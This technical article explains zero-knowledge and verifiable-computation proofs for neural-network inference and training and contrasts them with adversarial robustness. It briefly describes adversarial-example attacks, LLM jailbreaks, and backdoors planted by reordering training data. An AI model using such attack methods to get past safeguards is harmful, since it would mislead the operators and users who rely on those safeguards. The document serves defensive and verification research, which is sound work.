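# Verifiable computation in machine learning: proofs of correct execution and how they differ from adversarial robustness

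## Background: provers, verifiers and neural networks

Verifiable computation is a branch of cryptography that lets one party run a computation and then convince a second party that the result is correct. The second party can check the result with less computation than repeating the work would take. In machine learning, the work is running or training a neural network. Cryptographers have studied the general problem since the 1980s and its application to neural networks since about 2017. Adversarial robustness is a separate field that studies how a model behaves when someone picks inputs to fool it.

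A customer who pays to use a large language model can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the provider's temptation to substitute a different model. The provider can advertise Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and answer with the 70-billion version, or with a copy of the large model whose numbers it has rounded coarsely to save memory. A model of this type performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per adjustable number for each word fragment it writes, so switching to the smaller model cuts the arithmetic nearly sixfold.

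Some resellers do seem to substitute one model for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 model endpoints from three of these services by fingerprinting, which compares a model's replies to chosen prompts with the replies of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. Three services are a small sample, and Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it.

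Statistical tests also get weaker when the provider cheats only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that diverts each request to a cheaper model with some small probability, so most replies are still genuine. It allows a usable test to flag an honest provider up to 10% of the time. Even a good test of this kind assesses only the service as a whole, so a customer cannot use it to check which model produced a particular answer. A cryptographic proof can make that check possible for a single answer.

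### Neural networks as arithmetic

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a further list of numbers b, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function σ:

y = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, an output with weights 2 and −4 and an added constant of 1 computes 2·3 − 4·1 + 1 = 3 on the inputs 3 and 1, and ReLU leaves the 3 unchanged. On the inputs 1 and 3 it computes −9, which ReLU replaces with 0. The results become the inputs to the next layer. Without σ, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication. But σ also causes much of the difficulty with proofs, because most proof systems handle additions and multiplications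 easily and comparisons badly.

Inference means running the trained network on an input. A language model does this once for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. Such models contain other non-linear steps, but most of their computation is matrix multiplication.

Training uses examples x₁, x₂, … with correct answers y₁, y₂, … to set the network's weights θ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output f_θ(xᵢ) is from yᵢ, and training looks for the weights that minimize the sum of all the ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) (Peng, Zhao et al., 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). In practice, the computer runs the network on a small batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic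 as inference, but the chain of computation is far longer because a large training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

### The vocabulary of proof systems

The *prover* runs a computation and must convince others that it did so as claimed. The *verifier* checks the proof, which takes far less work than redoing the computation. In the example above, the company that runs the model is the prover and its customer is the verifier. The *statement* is the public claim, for instance that this reply is the output of the advertised model on this prompt. The *witness* is the set of private values that make the claim true, typically the weights, which the company treats as a trade secret. Peng and colleagues write the claim as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where the prompt x and the reply ŷ are public and the weights θ are part of the witness.

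That equation alone proves very little. For almost any prompt and reply, some set of weights produces that reply from that prompt, so a dishonest company could satisfy the equation with a tiny network made for the purpose. The statement therefore has to identify the model. Usually, its public part includes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and the θ in the equation must match it.

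A proof system has *completeness* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, as when a company that ran the 405-billion-parameter model proves this to its customer. It has *soundness* if a cheating prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted, so a company that ran the small model but claims to have run the large one will almost certainly fail, whatever it sends. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes two strengths of soundness. A proof in the strict sense is sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against a cheater who cannot break the underlying cryptography in a feasible time. Most zero-knowledge systems for neural networks produce arguments, though nearly everyone calls them proofs.

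*Zero-knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. A customer who checks proofs for a thousand replies learns no more about the model's weights than they could from the replies alone. The replies may still reveal something about the weights, since they carry information about the model.

A *zkSNARK*, or "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", puts these properties into a convenient form. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message. "Of knowledge" means, roughly, that the proof shows the prover has a witness, not just that one exists. With a zkSNARK, the company could attach a small file to each reply, and any customer could check it without contacting the company again. However, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*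 that people in the blockchain business often write "ZK" for proofs that are merely succinct and may hide nothing.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

A transcript of every intermediate value can prove that a computation was done correctly. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) explains that the verifier must read the whole transcript to check it, which is as much work as running the computation. The verifier can avoid this work by checking a random summary of the result instead and accepting a tiny chance of error.

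Rūsiņš Freivalds found a very simple case in 1977 for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. A prover supplies three matrices and claims that AB = C. The verifier picks a random vector v and compares Cv with A(Bv), which are always equal if C is correct. The verifier computes Bv first and then multiplies the result by A, so it never has to multiply two matrices.

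This small example uses Thaler's version of the check. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101, and the random vector has the form v = (1, r), with r drawn from 0 to 100. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and B has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). Their true product has the rows (4, 9) and (7, 7), but a faulty server returns a C with the rows (4, 9) and (7, 8). The verifier draws r = 5 and computes Bv = (7, 21), then A(Bv) = (49, 42). But Cv = (49, 47), so the verifier rejects C.

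The verifier could have accepted the wrong C, whose second row gives 7 + 8r instead of 7 + 7r. These agree only when r = 0, so the verifier misses the error with probability 1/101. For n × n matrices and a prime p, the probability is at most (n − 1)/p, because each row becomes a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1, and two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than n − 1 values of r. With n = 4,096 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the chance of a miss is below one in 500 trillion.

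For two-by-two matrices, the check takes twelve multiplications, while computing the product takes only eight. The check takes fewer multiplications on larger matrices, because it needs about 3n² and the schoolbook method needs n³. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

This check works only if the server doesn't know r before it answers. If it had known that r would be 5, it could have returned (2, 8) as the second row, with both entries wrong, and still passed, because 2 + 8·5 = 42. The prover has to choose its answer before it learns the challenge, and every proof system needs a way to enforce that order.

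Similar checks are used on current models. In *Maverick* (2026), a system for checking language-model inference on a remote server, the customer's machine multiplies each weight matrix by a challenge vector in advance, keeps the short results, and can then delete the weights. Freivalds' check does not verify a whole network by itself, because the verifier would need to see the result of every matrix product and the check does not cover the non-linear functions between them. Later protocols avoid much of this problem with sum-check, which reduces a claim about a large sum to a check at one random point.

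### From interactive proofs to neural networks

The idea of a proof as a conversation goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which let the verifier flip coins and ask questions, and also defined zero-knowledge. An example from the 1989 journal version shows how a conversation can convince. A number y is a square modulo m if some number z gives z² = y modulo m. Modulo 7, 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3 is not. When m is large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows a fast way to tell. A prover who can tell wants to convince the verifier that y is not a square. The verifier secretly flips a coin, picks a random z, and sends either z² or z²·y, depending on the flip. If y is not a square, only z² is a square, so the prover can name the coin flip every time. If y is a square, the two kinds of message look exactly alike and the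 prover can only guess. A lying prover passes twenty rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

A verifier who follows the rules learns nothing else, since it already knew its own coin flips. But a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's definition of zero-knowledge rules this out. It requires that any verifier, even one that cheats, could have computed what it sees, or something close to it, knowing only that the statement is true. For a model's owner, the protection against cheating verifiers is the important part, because a customer might send malformed challenges to try to extract weights.

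Provers in this early theory could have unlimited computing power, which made it impractical for commercial services. In *Delegating Computation* (2008; full version 2017), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied feasible computations that a weak device delegates to a more powerful one. Their prover runs in time polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's running time is close to proportional to the input length, multiplied by a factor that grows with the computation's depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Neural networks suit this method well because they do a large amount of arithmetic within each layer and have comparatively few layers.

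Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) applied the approach to neural networks in *SafetyNets*, as far as they knew for the first time. They wanted to catch a "lazy" cloud provider that secretly runs a simpler network. To fit the protocol, their networks square each value instead of applying ReLU, and all numbers are integers modulo a large prime. These changes did little harm to accuracy, which was 99.4% on the MNIST handwritten digits and 75.22% on the TIMIT speech benchmark. For the speech network, the client checked results 8 to 82 times faster than it could have computed them, with a chance of missing a wrong result below one in a billion. The server's work rose by 5%. The client still has to go through all the weights, but it saves time by doing this once for a batch of 256 to 2,048 inputs.

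That also means the client holds the weights. SafetyNets provides no privacy, so a company with a secret model could not use it. Ghodsi and colleagues add in a footnote that the protocol detects only incorrect execution, so if a correctly executed network misclassifies a digit, the client still accepts the proof.

Zero-knowledge systems followed, and Peng and colleagues start their account of them with zkDT (2020), which let the owner of a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) prove its predictions and accuracy without showing the tree. VeriML extended proofs to steps of training in 2021. Qu, Sun and colleagues had a zero-knowledge proof for language models by 2025, described in *zkGPT*. *Sable* (2026) reports that zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor for GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. FlashProve, a 2026 system, handles a far larger model.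 According to *Maverick*, it needs 58.8 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, to prove a single token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and the verifier then needs about 21 seconds. At that rate, proving a reply of a few hundred tokens one token at a time would take hours.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. For example, adding a few faint grey pixels to a scanned cheque can make a network read a 1 as a 7. A model is *locally robust* at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives the same answer on every input within ε of x. For images, ε is often the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

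## Deciding what to prove: correct execution or robustness

Suppose a bank lets customers photograph cheques with their phones and pays an outside company to read the amounts with a neural network. The company could cheat by running a cheaper network than the one the bank chose, and a customer could cheat by altering the photograph. A proof of correct execution protects the bank from the company but not from the customer, so the bank has to decide which threat it is worried about before it asks for a proof.

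### Two different claims

Let c be a public commitment to the network's weights, and let F be the fixed procedure that computes an output from weights and an input. The execution claim for an input x and an output y is:

there are weights W that match c and give F(W, x) = y

A shorter way to write this is y = f(x), where f is the network with the committed weights. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so *Sable* adds a random seed r and writes y = F(W, x, r). The robustness claim is that the same network is locally robust at x:

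f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x

The execution claim concerns one input, whereas the robustness claim concerns every input near x. If inputs are real numbers, there are infinitely many such inputs, and the network never runs on most of them. A prover can establish the execution claim by having weights consistent with it. A single example cannot establish the robustness claim, although a single nearby x′ with a different answer refutes it.

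A small network with two inputs, a and b, makes this concrete:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(−a + 2b)

score = h₁ − h₂

The network answers class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. On the input (10, 9), h₁ is 20 − 9 = 11 and h₂ is −10 + 18 = 8, so the score is 3 and the answer is A. On the input (9, 10), h₁ is 8 and h₂ is 11, so the score is −3 and the answer is B. A server that runs the network correctly can give a valid proof for each result. But the answers differ even though the inputs differ by only 1 in each number, so the network is not robust at (10, 9) for ε = 1.

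If both proofs refer to the same commitment, together they prove that the committed network is fragile at that point. Proofs of execution can refute robustness in this way, but establishing it would take a proof for every nearby input, which is infeasible for inputs as large as images. With whole-number inputs, only nine points differ from (10, 9) by at most one in each coordinate, counting the point itself, so nine proofs would cover them all. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker may change each number by up to 8, there can be as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions of the image, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰.

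Proving robustness therefore takes an argument that covers the whole neighbourhood at once. Near (10, 9), both 2a − b and −a + 2b are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the score simplifies to 3(a − b). The answer stays A as long as a is larger than b, so the network is robust at (10, 9) for every ε below 0.5. It fails at ε = 0.5, where the attacker can reach (9.5, 9.5) and bring the score to zero. Robustness certificates extend this kind of reasoning to networks with far too many ReLUs to analyse by hand.

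### Two different adversaries

For an execution proof, the adversary is the party that runs the model. The threat model in *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, allows a malicious provider to substitute another model, round or delete weights without notice, make up outputs and forge proofs. Its version of soundness requires that, for every efficient provider of this kind and every false output y* ≠ f(x),

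Pr[the verifier accepts y* with the forged proof π*] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security parameter that the designers choose, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that customers also cannot check the hidden instructions that a provider puts in front of a prompt, or how much reasoning the provider lets the model do. Some developers want such proofs for their own protection. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report mentions insiders who might tamper with a deployed model, and quotes a public commitment by Anthropic to develop a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights.

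A *Sable* client verifying a proof still has to trust the registry that publishes the model commitment, its own software for splitting text into tokens, and a random number it chooses, which fixes the sampling seed. If the server supplied the commitment, it could commit to any model.

In robustness research, the adversary is whoever supplies the input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker as having "exactly one ability", to modify the input. The strongest version of the attacker knows every weight in the model but cannot change any of them. Robustness research assumes that the server runs the model correctly. An execution proof can verify this, but it doesn't show whether the input was altered. If an altered cheque makes a company's network misread the amount, the company can still give a valid proof that the network produced that reading.

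Cryptographers prove soundness once for a protocol, and the proof covers any network correctly encoded in it. Local robustness, however, depends on the specific weights and input, so each new pair needs its own proof.

### Four combinations

The small network can illustrate every combination of honest or dishonest execution with a robust or fragile model. If the server is honest, the customer gets a valid proof whether the answer is stable or fragile. On (20, 5), h₁ is 35 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 35, and no change of one unit in each number comes close to flipping the answer. On (10, 9), the answer is fragile, but the proof is equally valid. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* presented the first zkSNARK proof for a full-resolution model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as a defence against "malicious, lazy, or buggy" providers.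 Proofs for models of this size also work the same way whether or not the model was trained to withstand altered images.

Suppose the server skips the computation and answers B to everything. On (10, 9), a customer who sees only the B can't tell whether the server lied or someone changed the input to (9, 10) on its way there. A proof would distinguish the two cases, since the lying server has no valid proof for (10, 9). The network is robust on (20, 5), but this doesn't help the customer because the server never ran it.

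A provider can advertise a model that did well in robustness tests and secretly serve a cheaper one. The test results then don't apply to the model that produced the answer. An execution proof rules out this substitution if its commitment covers the same weights that the testers examined, so a customer who cares about robustness may well need both the tests and the proof.

### What people want proved

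People who ask for a "verified" model may have any of several claims in mind.

| What someone wants to know | Statement | Does a proof of execution cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| This model answered | y = f(x) for the committed f | Yes |
| This training happened | The weights result from running a stated procedure on committed data | Yes |
| This score was reached | The committed f has accuracy of at least t on the test set S | Yes, for that S only |
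| This answer is stable | f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x | No, unless the computation is itself a check of a robustness certificate |
| This model is good | No agreed formula | No |

Even a proof of correct execution covers only the committed model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, point out that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name. Most proof systems work with whole numbers, so the committed model is usually a rounded version of the one the developer trained. In Lim and Yong's early experiments with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the rounding left only 12 bits for the values that pass between layers, and the model produced nonsense. A sound proof system would still have accepted a proof that the model had computed this output correctly. With about 24 bits, the output was no longer nonsense, and the rounded model agreed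 with the original on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions in a test text. Lim and Yong add that such a proof shows only what the rounded model outputs on a given input. It is not evidence that the provider ran the original model earlier, and the provider may have produced the reply some other way.

*Sable* also includes the rule for when a reply ends in the statement to be proved. Without that rule, the first half of a correct reply would count as correct, and a server could save money by cutting its answers short.

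A proof of training has similar limits. Peng and colleagues define it as showing that the weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. Such a proof would catch some of the deviations that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) warns about, such as a fine-tuning service that skips part of a customer's data. Some proofs certify only one property of the training, for instance that every step added the promised random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. None of these proofs shows that the data was good or that the finished model has no backdoor, a hidden property that lets whoever holds a key change its answers.

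A proof of a model's test score establishes its accuracy only on the data tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who sees the audit data in advance can certify a model with over 99% accuracy on that data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proof system worked as designed, because the certified statement was true and covered only the audit data. Proofs about robustness tests have a similar limit. A company could prove that it ran a particular attack on its model and that the attack failed on 60% of the images, but a different attack might still succeed on those images.

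A company can prove that an answer is stable by checking a robustness certificate inside the proof. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this and describes local robustness as "comparatively underexplored" next to inference and training. A proof can help show whether a model is good only for the parts of that question that someone has written as a computation.

### How researchers attack and harden models

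The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an alteration too small to see could change how a network classified an image. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too, including some trained on different data. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore weak protection, because an attacker can prepare the image using their own network.

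Random changes rarely work, so the attacker has to search. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the first method looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label t:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that linear classifiers also have this weakness, which many people had seen as a flaw of deep networks in particular. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs and an attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With thousands of inputs, this shift can be large even for a tiny ε, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. The small network behaves like this near (10, 9), where its score is 3a − 3b. An attacker who knows the weights lowers a and raises b. With ε = 1, the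 score falls by 1 · (3 + 3) = 6, from 3 to −3. Most current attacks on image models take many small steps of this sort, recomputing the best direction each time and staying within ε of the original input.

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts such an attack inside the training loop:

minimize over θ the sum over i of max ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all changes δ of size at most ε

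The inner step looks for the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed images. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation and with the usual test on CIFAR-10. In that test, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers measure the result as *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. This figure can only overestimate a model's true robustness at that ε, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A serious evaluation therefore has to include attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have beaten more than 50 defences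 from leading conferences. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* reports that when they ran it on more than 50 defended models, many of the original robustness figures were over 10 percentage points too high.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the AutoAttack results from RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard. For each data set, the table gives the most robust model and the best ordinary model, which had no adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

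| Data set | Largest change per colour value | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies about 38% of images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to four steps. Robust models are also less accurate on normal images. Part of this gap exists because the best ordinary models use different designs, but when Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The leaderboard may miss more recent progress because its newest model dates from 2024.

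Robust accuracy also depends on the choice of attack. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case across attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that methodological flaws are common in tests of the attacks, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues argue against equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol. They rank models without attacking them, by checking whether the parts of an image that most affect the output follow the image's visible structure. Their ranking agrees with attack-based rankings on about 84% of model pairs and is much faster than attack-based testing. AutoAttack, for example, took 5.4 hours to test one large model on 1,000 images. But Wang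 and colleagues say that a general theoretical link between their measure and robustness is still missing, so the measure is better suited to screening models than to settling a claim about robustness.

Language models make the problem harder. Robustness to small changes in images is the easier problem, and Rando and colleagues write that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. For images, ε roughly defines which inputs should get the same answer, but text has no such rule because changing one word can rightly change the reply. Research on language models focuses instead on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The equivalent robustness claim would be that f(x) is harmless for every possible prompt x, but the set of prompts is unbounded and "harmless" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the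 field has simply moved on from a toy problem to the real one. Attacks on large models are also expensive, so *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that fewer independent teams will try to break published defences. A defence may therefore remain unbroken because few people have tested it.

### Whether the two fields are really one

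Researchers in both fields define an adversary, list its powers and look for a guarantee. Soundness has to hold for every efficient cheating prover, much as robustness has to hold for every nearby input, so someone might object that the distinction between correct execution and robustness is artificial.

Cryptography can also make classifiers robust. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) builds learning problems in which the inputs carry digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker has to forge a signature to fool the classifier. One construction can start from an ordinary, vulnerable classifier but relies on detecting tampered inputs. Another needs no tamper detection but works only for a learning problem designed for that construction. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack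 Transferable?* (2025) also builds a defence from encryption and signatures, and proves it robust against attackers with a limited budget.

These results show that the two fields can share tools. They help in practice when someone trustworthy can sign the inputs before an attacker can alter them. The bank can't arrange this, because the photograph comes from the customer's own phone and the customer may be the attacker.

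Neither guarantee implies the other. The honest server on (10, 9) gives correct execution without robustness, and the lying server on (20, 5) has a robust model without correct execution. The levels of protection are also very different. *Sable* puts a cheating prover's chance of success at about one in 10³¹ for each attempt, while under AutoAttack, the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies more than a third of the images. Cryptographers can reach such small probabilities because they design their protocols around problems they have good reason to think are hard. Attacking an ordinary image classifier doesn't require solving such a problem, and someone who knows the weights can calculate which way to change each pixel.

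## Fixing the model, the data and the random seed with commitments

Claims about execution, training and test scores all refer to a committed model or a committed dataset. To make a commitment, a company feeds a message m, such as a file of weights, and a fresh random number ρ into a public function and publishes the short result:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

The company can later *open* the commitment by revealing m and ρ, and anyone can then recompute com and compare. Luck and colleagues require the commitment to be *hiding*, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, which protects the company's weights. They also require it to be *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different messages that open the same com, which protects the customer from a company that switches models after an audit. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company never opens the commitment, and m and ρ stay in the witness.

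A cryptographic hash function H is enough to build a commitment. It turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Some files must share a value, because there are more possible files than 32-byte values, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. The company can publish H(ρ ‖ m), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Without ρ, anyone could test a guess at m. For example, if the company's secret model were a free one from the internet, a competitor could hash the public file and see that it matched.

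### Hash trees

If a company hashes a whole dataset in one go, a verifier needs the whole dataset to check a single record. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four records r₀ to r₃, the prover computes:

1. a hash of each record with its position: L₀ = H(0 ‖ r₀), L₁ = H(1 ‖ r₁), L₂ = H(2 ‖ r₂), L₃ = H(3 ‖ r₃)
2. a hash of each pair: A = H(L₀ ‖ L₁), B = H(L₂ ‖ L₃)
3. the root: R = H(A ‖ B)

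The prover publishes only R. To open r₂, it sends r₂, L₃ and A. The verifier computes L₂ from r₂, then B from L₂ and L₃, then H(A ‖ B), and compares the result with R. To pass off a different record as r₂, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one level to the tree and one hash to the opening. With 2²⁰ records, about a million, an opening needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

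*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking outsourced training, includes the position in each hash, as in step 1. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) hashes each example with its label, source, licence and a digest of the preprocessing.

The tree is binding but not automatically hiding. Opening r₂ reveals L₃, and if r₃ is only the amount on a cheque, the verifier can hash every plausible amount until one matches. A private dataset therefore needs a random number in every record, or a zero-knowledge opening that keeps the record and the hashes in the witness. The choice of hash function then affects how much computation the proof takes. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that a proof needs about 7,500 equations to check one SHA-256 step but only about 75 for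 Poseidon, a hash function that uses finite-field arithmetic. Outside a proof, SHA-256 is much faster than Poseidon on ordinary chips.

### Polynomial commitments

A Merkle tree is convenient for opening one record, but a proof about a neural network usually involves all the weights at once. A *polynomial commitment* lets the verifier check a single number that depends on every weight.

The small network from the previous section has the weights 2, −1, −1 and 2 in its first layer. They can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial:

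P(X) = 2 − X − X² + 2X³

The prover commits to P, the verifier picks a random point, say X = 3, and the prover opens the commitment there to show that P(3) = 44. In many proof systems, the check of the network's arithmetic ends in a claim about this kind of value. A provider that secretly ran the network with 3 as the last weight would get 71, which doesn't match the commitment. As in Freivalds' check, a random point almost certainly exposes the switch if the prime modulus is large.

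Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg introduced a scheme in 2010, now known as KZG, in which the commitment and the opening stay the same size however many weights there are. It starts from a secret number τ and the public values g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on. Here g belongs to a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out τ from these values. The prover multiplies powers of the public values together to get

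C = g² · (g^τ)⁻¹ · (g^(τ²))⁻¹ · (g^(τ³))² = g^P(τ)

so it has evaluated P at τ without knowing τ. To open C at 3, it uses the fact that P(X) − 44 is zero at X = 3 and so must be divisible by X − 3:

2X³ − X² − X − 42 = (X − 3)(2X² + 5X + 14)

The prover sends g^Q(τ), where Q is the second factor. The verifier uses a pairing, an operation that can multiply two hidden exponents, to check that P(τ) − 44 = (τ − 3)·Q(τ). If the prover claimed 71 instead of 44, the division would leave a remainder, so no suitable Q would exist. Plain KZG has no ρ, so keeping a model private requires a version with added randomness.

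Anyone who knows τ can break the binding property by finding other weights whose polynomial has the same value at τ. The parameters should therefore come from a joint protocol that outputs only the public values and discards τ, as *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* recommends. Polynomial commitments built from hash functions need no such secret. The prover encodes the data with an error-correcting code and puts the result in a Merkle tree. Xia and colleagues say these commitments may withstand quantum computers, but report that committing to a polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and proving one opening takes 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. A provider can commit to fixed weights once and reuse the commitment, although each new proof needs a new opening.

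Shang, Yu and Chen (*Fine-Tuning Integrity*, 2026) encode a table of weights as a polynomial in two variables, where the weight in row i and column j is the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. For tables of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a 256-bit prime, comparing two different polynomials at a random point fails to reveal the difference with probability roughly one in 10⁷³. They use such checks to prove that a fine-tuned model differs from its base model only by an update of an agreed form.

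### What to commit to

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a compact formula for what a developer should publish before training starts:

h = H( H(architecture specification) ‖ dataset root ‖ initial-weight root )

Besides the layers, the specification lists the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the batch size, the random seeds, the number format and the order in which the chips add numbers. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, so the design can stay secret. But the formula has no ρ and the developer publishes the three inner values, so anyone could compute the root of a public dataset in the same format and order and find out whether the developer used it.

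The formula covers the start of a training run. Other claims require commitments to other items, and the table lists what can go wrong when a commitment leaves one out.

| Item | Claims that need it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | All | The same weights compute a different function |
| Final weights | All | The provider passes an audit with one model and serves another |
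| Initial weights | Training | The trainer starts from a model that has already learned from undeclared data |
| Dataset | Training, test scores | The prover adds, drops or replaces records afterwards |
| Preprocessing | All | The network receives something other than the declared input |
| Batch order | Training | The same records produce a different model |
| Random seed | Training, sampled replies | The prover switches seeds until it likes the result |
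| Sampling settings | Language-model replies | The provider makes a rare reply likely |
| Number format and order of additions | Training, repeated runs | An honest run and a dishonest one become hard to tell apart |

A network's function depends on its architecture as well as its weights. On the input (20, 5), the small network scores 35, but the same weights without the ReLUs give 45. Preprocessing also affects the result. If the cheque-reading company crops a photograph so that 7,100 becomes 100, it can still prove that its network read the cropped image correctly, so the bank needs a proof that starts from the photograph it sent.

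Batch order matters because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards a target at each step. If the targets are 4 and then 8, the weight moves to 2 and then to 5. In the reverse order, it moves to 4 and stays there.

An attacker can harm a model by changing only the order of its training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without altering any images. Its test accuracy was 90.5% with the normal random order and 78% to 80% when they changed only the order of the batches. When they also rearranged the images between batches, accuracy fell to roughly the level of random guessing. They could also plant backdoors by choosing genuine images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that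 of doctored ones. A commitment to the dataset alone would not have exposed these attacks.

Su and colleagues address the problem by publishing the data order and the seeds before training, so anyone can reconstruct every batch. Akgül and colleagues also offer a private mode, in which the trainer proves that each batch comes from the committed dataset and follows the agreed sampling rule, without revealing which records it contains. The trainer must not be free to choose the seed, because they could commit to a harmful one.

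For language models, the sampling settings include the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A provider that can set the temperature and the seed after seeing the prompt could generate many replies, keep the shortest, and still give a valid proof that the committed model produced it.

The order of additions can change the result because computers round after each step. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two fours first gives 1,010. An auditor who repeats a training run has to know the order to reproduce the exact result, or else allow for small differences.

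The final weights must be linked to the run that produced them. In *OVIG*, the provider commits to a sequence of saved states. The first must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the customer receives. Any weights declared frozen in the task must be the same in both.

### Committing before the challenge

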